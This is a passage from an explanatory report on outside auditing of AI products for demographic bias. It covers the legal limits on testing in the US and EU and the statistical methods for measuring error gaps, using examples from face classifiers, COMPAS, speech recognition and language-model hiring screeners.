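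Casper and colleagues' objection about the choice of inputs is their most important one for measuring an error gap. Access to the model's parameters would not remove it, because the auditor would still have to decide whom to include in the test. The number of possible inputs matters less, because auditors can estimate an average error rate from a random sample of the people on whom customers use the product, although they will miss some rare and serious failures. A developer who knows the test could also adjust the model's answers to it, as Casper and colleagues warn.

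The objections about explanations and repairs concern the causes of a gap, not its size. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and a court may want to know both.

### US law on contracts, hacking and copyright

The contract a customer accepts may forbid some kinds of test. Companies commonly ban reverse engineering, automated queries or fake accounts, and some business software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests. An auditor who breaks such a term risks a lawsuit, but losing the account is the more immediate danger. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers' enforcement systems could suspend researchers' accounts for evaluating a model, and that few developers had an adequate appeals process.

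The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, adds a criminal risk. It forbids people to use a computer without authorisation or beyond what they are authorised to do. Before 2020, it was unclear whether a researcher who broke a website's terms of service had committed a crime under it.

In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics who wanted to use fictitious profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination asked a federal court in Washington to settle the matter. In March 2020 the judge concluded that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the act, and dismissed the case because the planned research would therefore not be a crime under it. Other courts do not have to follow this decision.

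In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, but not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. The case concerned a Georgia police sergeant who had used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money. An auditor with a valid account who sends a model ordinary inputs is therefore fairly safe from prosecution under the Act. Evading a block or continuing after the company has withdrawn access is much riskier. The court left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can.

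In 2022 the Justice Department announced that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites would not by itself justify charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A later administration can change that policy, and companies can still sue. The data company hiQ, which copied public LinkedIn profiles, won early rulings on LinkedIn's hacking claims, but a court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

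Copyright law can also affect auditors who get around a technical barrier. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass access controls on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions, and an existing one covers good-faith research into security flaws. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias and share their methods and findings, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

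The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, recommended refusing the exemption. She agreed that research into the trustworthiness of AI was important, but thought that legislators or another agency might be better placed to address it. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports her legal reason, which was that the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, had taken a different view.

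Refusing the exemption did not make ordinary testing illegal. If the Register is right, an exemption would not have helped a researcher whose account a company had closed, because the company could still keep it closed. But an auditor who bypasses an access control to look for bias has no exemption written for that purpose.

The U.S. Copyright Office began a new Section 1201 proceeding in June 2026. It has grouped the petitions for new exemptions into ten classes, and the first comments are due on 7 December (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, which it will examine again. The new rules will apply from October 2027, so the 2024 refusal stands until then.

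### A right to data under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data from "very large" online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), "vetted" researchers can request data to study systemic risks in the EU. These risks include harm to fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. The researchers apply through a national regulator and must belong to a research organisation, so a newsroom would need an academic partner. A wider range of researchers, including some at nonprofits, also has a right to data that is already publicly accessible on the service.

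Zaccour and colleagues note that vetted access can go well beyond what a customer sees, to performance figures, training data and source code. They add that a company cannot refuse on commercial grounds alone. The company can still ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules, according to Schumacher (2026) in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*. The decision rests on ChatGPT's web search, which 159.1 million people in the EU use. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), who had argued for such a designation since 2023, say it is unclear how far the rules cover conversations that involve no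 search. They think researchers could still argue that the chat function is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

As of early December 2026, researchers cannot yet use this right with ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the obligations start in January 2027, and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives the same month. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) puts the deadline at the end of November, but the act gives newly designated services four months, which supports the later date.

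Researchers can already use Article 40 to request data on AI features inside services that the Commission designated earlier. Harrington and Vermeulen report that AlgorithmWatch and another group, AI Forensics, have asked Microsoft for data on how the public uses its Copilot chatbot. AlgorithmWatch is also using vetted access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. But Article 40 does not cover police face matchers, credit scorers or hiring tools, because none of them is a platform or search engine with tens of millions of users.

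### Holding data on ethnicity

To measure a gap between ethnic groups, an auditor has to know which group each person in the test belongs to. Unless an exception applies, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so auditing for gaps by sex or age is legally simpler.

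To use personal data, an outside auditor can rely on people's explicit consent, or on national or EU laws that permit research with safeguards. Consent works for volunteers who pose for photographs or read sentences aloud, but it is hard to get from thousands of people in old court records. An auditor who invents job applicants avoids the problem, because data about someone who does not exist is not personal data.

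The AI Act has a separate exception for detecting and correcting bias. It originally covered only providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and only for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment (van Bekkum, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, 2024). In July 2026 the EU replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and "deployers", the organisations that use them. The amending regulation entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

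Under *Article 4a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that uses sensitive data must show that it could not detect and correct bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. Zaccour and colleagues' results would support a claim that synthetic data is not good enough. The company must also secure the sensitive data, record why it needed it, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. According to the National Law Review (2026), the Commission had proposed to allow any "necessary" processing, but the Council and Parliament insisted on "strictly necessary", as the EU's data protection authorities had recommended.

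Article 4a does not mention outside auditors. It forbids a company to pass the sensitive data to other parties or let them see it, so the company cannot rely on the article to share its ethnicity records with a newspaper or university. An auditor might claim to be a deployer, which the AI Act defines as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes this a weak argument. It justifies the extension to deployers partly by the biases that their own actions can cause, which suggests that the extension is meant for organisations that use a product to make decisions about people. A newspaper that buys access only to test the product does not fit that description well.

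Outside auditors therefore cannot use the Article 4a exception and must rely on the ordinary GDPR exceptions. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that Article 4a may give companies a clearer way to test for discrimination in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, but it does not oblige them to test.

### Safe harbours and why companies resist them

A safe harbour would reduce the legal risk of outside testing. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one in which companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith and reporting problems responsibly. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend a similar safe harbour, with fast appeals for researchers who lose their accounts. They also recommend that an independent body run researcher access, so that developers no longer choose their own examiners.

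Some developers had adopted safe harbours by August 2024, but only within their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. Harrington and Vermeulen doubted that these promises were strong enough to stop legal risk from deterring research. The promises are especially ill-suited to an audit of demographic gaps, because a higher error rate for Black speakers is not a security vulnerability and may not be covered.

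Companies say they limit outside access to protect their intellectual property and to keep people from learning how a system works and gaming it. They withhold training data because disclosure could bring legal trouble, damage their reputation or help competitors. Cen and Alur add that anyone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct a model, and suggest that a cap might be appropriate. A safe harbour could also protect people who attack a product and then claim they were doing research.

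These are much better reasons for protecting source code and training data than for stopping an auditor from measuring an error gap. The auditor needs only the answers that the company already sells. A fraudster might benefit from knowing how a fraud detector works, but not from knowing that it wrongly flags one ethnic group more often. A cap of several thousand queries would still allow many useful audits. Zaccour and colleagues point out that audits are routine in finance, even though financial companies also have secrets.

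While lobbying the EU over the AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but having made it, Google has little ground to object when outsiders run black-box tests on its products.

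## Building a labelled test set and measuring the error gap

Once auditors have access to a product, they have to choose test cases for it. To measure an error gap, they need the right answer for every case, the group of every person in it, and enough people in each group to rule out chance. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) built such a test set for three products that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The versions it tested are long out of date, but auditors today face the same choices.

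### The parliamentarians' benchmark

Researchers usually test face software on a benchmark, a fixed collection of photographs with known answers. Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two existing benchmarks. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government collection meant to be geographically diverse, and 86.2% of Adience, a collection for testing gender and age classifiers. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A (4.4%) were women with darker skin. The creators of many other collections had used face detection software to find the photographs, so people the software tended to miss were less likely to be included.

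Buolamwini and Gebru built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations are mostly at opposite ends of the skin-colour range. The portraits were free to reuse, and the sitters' names were public. Most sitters face the camera in reasonable light, so the audited products probably make more mistakes on ordinary snapshots.

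Buolamwini and Gebru classified skin colour using the Fitzpatrick scale, six skin types that dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Three people labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist made the final decision. The researchers then merged types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", so a label that was one step off would usually leave the person in the same group. They took each person's sex from names, titles and appearance.

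In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows how often each product got the person's sex wrong. The group sizes are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
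| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the benchmark but at least 61% of each product's errors. An auditor who looked at sex and skin type only separately would have missed how badly the products performed for them. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

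The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so photo quality could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included people of both skin types. The error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 23.8% and 36.0%, and no product misclassified any lighter-skinned women. That subset has only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so their true error rate could be as high as 12%, which is about half the lowest rate measured for darker-skinned women.

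The check does not show that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru, who could not see the training data, suggest that skin colour may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were scarce in it. Their results also don't directly measure errors in police face searches, which are a different task. A 2018 re-test of the same companies found smaller gaps.

### How certain an error rate is

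IBM's product misclassified about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women. Another 271 women would have produced a somewhat different number, so an auditor should publish a confidence interval with each rate. The Wilson interval works well for proportions, including small ones. With p for the observed error rate, n for the number of people and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

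IBM's classifier made 94 errors on 271 darker-skinned women, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 29.3% to 40.5% for the error rate. It made one error on 385 lighter-skinned men, for an interval of 0.05% to 1.5%. These intervals are too far apart for chance to explain the gap. IJB-A has 22 darker-skinned women, and a similar error rate on that group (8 of 22) would have given an interval of 20% to 57%.

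An error rate of zero needs an interval too. Microsoft's product made no errors on the 385 lighter-skinned men, but the interval for its error rate extends to about 1%. These intervals account only for chance in who was tested, not for the fact that members of parliament are older and more formally dressed than most people.

### Choosing groups and labels

The auditor should start with the groups that the product could harm and then consider combinations of them. In the UK police test, almost all the false matches among Black subjects were of women. A comparison by ethnicity alone would not have revealed this.

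Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type over race because people who identify as Black in the US have a wide range of skin tones, and because racial categories differ between countries and change over time. Skin type also suited photographs because default camera settings are often tuned for lighter skin. However, the six-type Fitzpatrick scale they used is coarse for darker skin, since three of its types cover people usually seen as White. Race is the better label for auditing a program such as COMPAS, which uses records rather than photographs.

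Auditors can ask people for their group or assign it themselves. Self-reported labels are generally better for ethnicity, gender identity and first language, which a stranger can easily get wrong. But some people will not answer, and those who do may not be typical. For example, *Common Voice*, a large public collection of recordings, makes its questions about accent, gender and age optional, according to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026). Assigned labels make more sense for traits an expert can see, such as skin type, or when the audit is about how other people perceive a person.

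Random mistakes in labelling people's groups make the error gap look smaller. Suppose the true error rates for two equally large groups are 5% and 10%, and the auditor assigns a random tenth of each group to the other. The measured rates will be 5.5% and 9.5%, so the gap shrinks from five points to four. Mistakes that are not random can make the gap look larger or smaller. For example, an auditor who guesses sex from photographs may mislabel the same faces that the product tends to misclassify, and then count the product's correct answers as errors.

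### Test cases the model has already seen

Developers gather much of their training data from public sources, so that data may include a public benchmark. A model can then do better on the benchmark than on new cases. If the auditor's cases for one group are public and those for another are new, the auditor could measure an error gap that customers would never experience.

For *Connecting the Dots*, a study of speech recognition, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) reduced the risk that developers had already trained on the test recordings by choosing ones they had not used in their own published tests. This is sensible, but a developer could still have trained on them. It is safer to collect new cases after the model's release and keep them private. Even then, a company may keep what customers send. For *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei,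 Choi and colleagues (2026) opted out of data collection at all six services they tested, so that the companies would not train on their recordings.

A model can also look good on cases that merely resemble its training data. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested an older speech recogniser trained on the LibriSpeech collection. Its word error rate was 1.8% on other LibriSpeech recordings but 32% on recordings Americans had made on mobile phones.

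### Testing the wrong population

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use "population bias" for the kind of error they found when they tested the Californian income model on people from other states. In an invented example, a model approves 80% of full-time workers and 20% of part-time workers, whatever their sex. Among the company's customers, 70% of the men and 70% of the women work full time, so the model approves 62% of each and the demographic parity gap is zero. In the auditor's sample, 80% of the men and 50% of the women work full time, so the model approves 68% of these men and 50% of these women, and the auditor reports a gap of 18 percentage points.

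Error rates can go wrong in the same way, and a larger sample from the same population will not help. Each group's error rate depends on who is in that group. The relative sizes of the groups affect only the overall error rate, so Buolamwini and Gebru could include far more darker-skinned people than a typical Swedish customer would meet without distorting the rate for any group.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the company run the model on its own records and release a version with added noise, or synthetic records that preserve the relationships the auditor needs. An auditor working without the company's help cannot rely on this, but can publish results for smaller categories, such as full-time and part-time workers, so that anyone who knows the real customer mix can recalculate the gap. The auditor can also test several populations and report the range of results.

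### How many people to test

Suppose a product's error rate is 5% for one group and 10% for another. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's "power") and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. With p₁ and p₂ for the two error rates and p̄ for their average, the number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

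The value 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With p̄ = 0.075, the formula gives (0.730 + 0.312)² / 0.0025, or about 435 people per group.

The required number rises steeply as the gap shrinks, because the gap is squared in the denominator.

| Error rates to tell apart | Comparisons | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 1 | 435 |
| 5% and 7.5% | 1 | 1,471 |
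| 5% and 6% | 1 | 8,158 |
| 5% and 10% | 6 (every pair of four groups) | 671 |
| 5% and 10% | 28 (every pair of eight groups) | about 870 |

The last two rows allow for the higher chance of a false alarm when an auditor makes several comparisons. Six independent comparisons at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time, so the auditor divides the 5% by the number of comparisons (the Bonferroni correction). Four groups then need about 2,700 people in total, and eight need about 7,000. By this standard, the parliamentarians' benchmark was too small to detect a five-point gap reliably but ample for gaps of 20 or 30 points.

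If one group is hard to recruit, the auditor can partly compensate by testing more people from the other, but the smaller group still has to be reasonably large. Even if the auditor knew the larger group's 5% error rate exactly, they would need about 185 people from the smaller group to detect that its error rate was 10%.

These numbers refer to people, not test cases. Several recordings of one speaker share an accent and a microphone, so they add less information than the same number of recordings from different speakers. With m recordings per person and a correlation of ρ between recordings of the same person, the auditor should divide the total number of recordings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the equivalent number of independent recordings. If 50 people each make 20 recordings and ρ is 0.2, the 1,000 recordings are equivalent to only about 208 independent ones. The error rates for speakers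 from the Pacific Northwest in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* come from about four hours of speech but only four speakers per group. The tests date from 2022, three years before publication, so the figures are weak evidence about those companies' current products.

In some fields, the right answers are hard to get. A lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan, so its records cannot show how many refused applicants would have repaid. *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback* (Das, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studies audits in which the lender grants some of those loans to find out. It proves that the number of extra outcomes needed also grows with the inverse square of the gap to be detected, and that it rises when one of the outcomes is rare in a group. The paper's methods cut the cost of such an audit by around half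 in experiments, but an outsider cannot make a bank lend money. *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-level Statistics* (Sabato and Yom-Tov) offers a weaker substitute that uses only each group's overall rates to calculate the smallest combination of inaccuracy and unfairness that could have produced them.

### When two fair-sounding measures disagree

Even with good data, an auditor's verdict can depend on the choice of measure. ProPublica's audit of COMPAS is the standard example. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared defendants' risk scores with whether they reoffended within two years, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction that they would.

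| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those who did not reoffend who had a medium or high score (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those who reoffended who had a low score (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as White defendants to have been marked as risky. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that the program was fair because a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either group, which is roughly what the third row shows.

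Northpointe's standard and ProPublica's cannot generally both be met. Let b be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the positive predictive value and FNR the false negative rate. The program correctly flags a fraction b(1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the share of people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

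FPR = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017. In ProPublica's data, b was about 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.39 for White ones. If the program had had a PPV of 61% and an FNR of 35% for both groups, its false positive rate would still have been 43% for Black defendants and 27% for White ones. All three measures can be equal for both groups only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program makes no false positives.

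Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as predictions of reoffending inflated the false positive rate. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica cited the likelihood ratio, which is the share of reoffenders whom the program flags divided by the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. The ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.2 for White defendants. ProPublica concluded that a White defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. This is a mistake. By ProPublica's own figures, 63% of Black defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 59% of White defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a score should change an estimate of the chance of reoffending, and the estimate before seeing the score was higher for Black defendants.

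*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica also kept too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1% from the correct 36.2%. Correcting this barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome. It did change the predictive values, which depend on the share of people who reoffended.

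Which measure to use depends on who is harmed by a mistake. A judge who reads a score wants to know how often it is right, while a defendant who would not reoffend cares about the risk of being flagged anyway. An auditor should state which harm the main measure reflects and publish the counts of right and wrong answers for each group, so that anyone who disagrees with the choice can calculate a different measure.

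### Speech recognition, in 2020 and now

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans. The study used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched for the speaker's age and gender and for clip length, and compared the products' output with human transcripts. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Microsoft had the lowest rates (27% and 15%) and Apple the highest (45% and 23%).

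Average error rates understated the practical difference. If a transcript is useless when more than half its words are wrong, then 23% of the transcripts for Black speakers were useless, compared with 1.6% for White speakers. The error rate was also higher for Black men (41%) than for Black women (30%).

Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the source of the gap. Almost all the words each group used were in the products' vocabularies, so missing words could not explain it. They also compared 206 pairs of identical short phrases, each pair spoken by a Black and a White speaker of the same gender and similar age. Error rates were still about twice as high on average for the Black speakers, which points to pronunciation and rhythm. The researchers considered a shortage of Black speakers in the training audio the likely cause, but they had no access to that audio.

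The White speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern US, so region might account for part of the gap. The median error rate for Black speakers was 38% in Princeville, a rural, almost entirely Black community in North Carolina. It was only 20% in Rochester, New York, where speakers used fewer features of African American Vernacular English, close to the 18% for White speakers in Sacramento. An auditor who had recorded Black speakers only in Rochester would have found almost no racial gap, and one who had recorded them only in Princeville would have found a larger gap than the study did.

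*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a review of corporate disclosures, lists this gap among the problems that companies reported neither before nor after the incident.

Ginjala and colleagues made the closest recent comparison by race, using nine models that anyone can download. Their test set, Fair-Speech, has about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same prompts, so differences in wording cannot explain the results. Black speakers had the highest error rate of the seven ethnic groups on every model. The choice of measure matters a great deal, as the results for three of the models show.

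| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Worst group's rate divided by best group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.0 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 3.1 |
| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.6% | not shown here | 1.6 |

Qwen made the fewest errors for Black speakers but had a large gap between Black and White speakers. Whisper's gap was small enough to be due to chance, but its ratio was slightly worse than Qwen's because it did much better for another group. Wav2Vec2 had the best ratio because it performed badly for every group. Of the three, Qwen would serve a Black customer best, which is a good reason to publish each group's error rate alongside any measure of the gap.

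There is less evidence about current commercial services. Metzger and colleagues tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, including Google's Chirp 3, mostly on speakers whose first language was not English. The gap between standard accents and the worst-served accent fell significantly over time on only two of eight sets of recordings, and on one of those it grew again with the latest releases. Choosing the worst of up to 22 accents makes the gap look larger than a typical speaker would experience, and with only 16 systems, the test could easily miss a slow improvement. The results still undermine the assumption that newer models will close the gap on their own.

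Mei and colleagues tested six commercial speech-to-text services on people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and on a comparison group. The services made more errors for people with aphasia, and more for African American than for White speakers. The ranking of the services depended on how the researchers cleaned the transcripts before counting errors. OpenAI's Whisper made fewer errors than Amazon's service when the researchers left in stutters and repeated phrases, but more when they removed them. All the transcripts date from October 2023, and Google has since replaced the model the researchers tested.

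A low average error rate can also hide the mistakes that matter most. In an emergency call or a taxi booking, for example, the street name may be the only word that counts. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a diverse group of Americans said US street names. On average, 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft got 44% of the names wrong.

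### A checklist of errors

Many of these problems leave traces that an auditor can look for before publishing.

| Error | How it shows in the data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people | The confidence interval for the gap includes zero | Test more people, or report that the result is inconclusive |
| Many cases from few people | The interval widens sharply when the auditor resamples people instead of cases | Calculate uncertainty by person |
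| Too many comparisons | One gap stands out, but it disappears in a second sample | Choose the main comparison in advance and correct for the rest |
| Groups too broad | Error rates differ widely within a group, as between Rochester and Princeville | Report smaller groups and combinations |
| Unreliable labels | Labellers disagree, or the gap changes when the auditor removes doubtful cases | Ask people directly, or use an expert |
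| Unequal photo or sound quality | The gap shrinks among cases of similar quality | Match the cases, as with the identical phrases |
| Test cases in the training data | The model does much better on old public cases than on similar new ones | Collect new cases and keep them private |
| Wrong population | The gap changes when the auditor reweights the sample by region, age or job | Publish results by category and limit the claim |
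| Unanswered cases | The model returns no answer more often for one group | Report refusals and failures separately for each group |
| Missing outcomes | The right answer is known only for people the model approved | Do not report a false negative rate |
| Inconsistent text cleaning | Products change rank under a different cleaning rule | Report results under several rules |
| A convenient measure | The difference, the ratio and the error rates favour different products | Publish the counts and explain the choice |
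| A model that changed during the test | The first cases get different answers when the auditor repeats them at the end | Record dates and versions, and rerun the test |

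## Matched-pair tests of language models

An auditor cannot calculate an error rate for a language model that scores job applicants, because nobody knows an applicant's correct score. The auditor can instead run a matched-pair test, for example by giving the model the same application under two names. The result shows whether the name affects the score, but not which score is better.

### Origins in tests of employers

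Social scientists and government agencies have used matched pairs to study discrimination by people for at least fifty years, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues. When researchers deal with employers or landlords only in writing, the test is called a correspondence experiment. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with distinctively White names got 50% more replies than those with distinctively Black names. In 2022 Patrick Kline and colleagues reported on about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. White names still had an advantage of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer and occupation. Gao, Jiang and Yan, who cite this figure in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), repeated the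 design with language models.

Researchers can send each employer only a few near-identical applications, because an employer who receives many will become suspicious. But an auditor can have a language model score thousands of versions of the same application, each in a fresh conversation.

### Building the pairs

Gaebler and colleagues tested language models as screeners for teaching jobs. They used a public-records request to get 1,373 real applications to a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview, and transcribed the interviews.

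The researchers first removed names, titles, pronouns, mentions of a husband or wife, and anything else in the applications that could contradict a new identity. A college can also reveal race or gender, so they replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random. They then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and two genders. Each version got matching pronouns and one of 20 names that they had picked from North Carolina's voter records because the names strongly signalled the group.

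Next, they asked the models to state the applicant's race and gender in each version. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the intended group. Without this check, an auditor who finds no gap cannot tell whether the model treats the groups equally or did not recognize the applicant's group.

The prompt contained a job description and instructions to write a paragraph on the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, then give scores from 1 to 5 for professionalism, experience, fit and whether to hire. The hiring score was the main measure.

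### A worked example

Suppose an auditor takes eight résumés, puts a woman's name and then a man's name on each, and has a model score every version five times. The table shows invented average scores.

| Résumé | Woman's name | Man's name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.0 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.6 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.6 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
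| 7 | 3.0 | 2.6 | +0.4 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 4.2 | +0.2 |
| Average | 3.6 | 3.4 | +0.2 |

The standard deviation of the eight differences is 0.185, so the standard error of their average is 0.185 / √8, or 0.065 points. With only eight pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.365 standard errors on either side of the average, from 0.05 to 0.35. The model therefore seems to favour the women's names slightly.

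If the same scores had come from eight women and eight unrelated men, the standard error would be 0.43 points, because some résumés are much stronger than others. The auditor would need about 42 times as many résumés to match the precision of the paired test.

The practical effect depends on the employer's cut-off. If everyone with a score of at least 4 gets an interview, the same three résumés succeed under either name. At a cut-off of 3.8, résumé 6 succeeds only with a woman's name.

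When the model answers yes or no, only the pairs with two different answers provide evidence of a gap. Gao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 24,024 pairs and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. In 953 pairs only the applicant with the White name got a yes, and in 443 only the applicant with the Black name did. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. With b and c for the two counts, McNemar's test calculates

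χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, and here the value is 186.

### What the teaching study found

*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, up from eight in the study's first version. The models generally rated women slightly above men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants slightly above White ones, on otherwise identical applications. According to the study's *Supplemental Material*, these differences would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest effects at the highest cut-offs.

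*The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes the same 11-model study, which the initiative funded, so it is not a second confirmation of its findings.

Before building the pairs, the researchers calculated the adverse impact ratio, the measure used in New York's hiring audits, from GPT-3.5's scores for the real applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants had higher success rates than White applicants when only a score of 5 counted as success. White applicants had higher rates at a cut-off of 4, and the groups were nearly equal at 3.

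These ratios are imprecise because only about 80 applicants were Hispanic and 312 were White. If a fifth of each group truly deserved a 5, the ratio would be 1, but chance could easily move the measured ratio anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6. Even a precise ratio would not have shown whether the model was biased or one group had stronger applicants. The paired test deals with both problems because all 801 applications appear in every group.

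A paired test can miss unequal treatment that does not depend on the name. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the real applications, the ratios barely changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict both from the remaining text. A screening tool that gives lower scores to applicants who use a certain dialect or have held a certain type of job could pass a name test and still disadvantage a group.

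Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the gaps come from post-training, the later stage of development in which companies adjust a model's behaviour, partly to correct biases. They did not test this explanation.

### Studies that found the opposite

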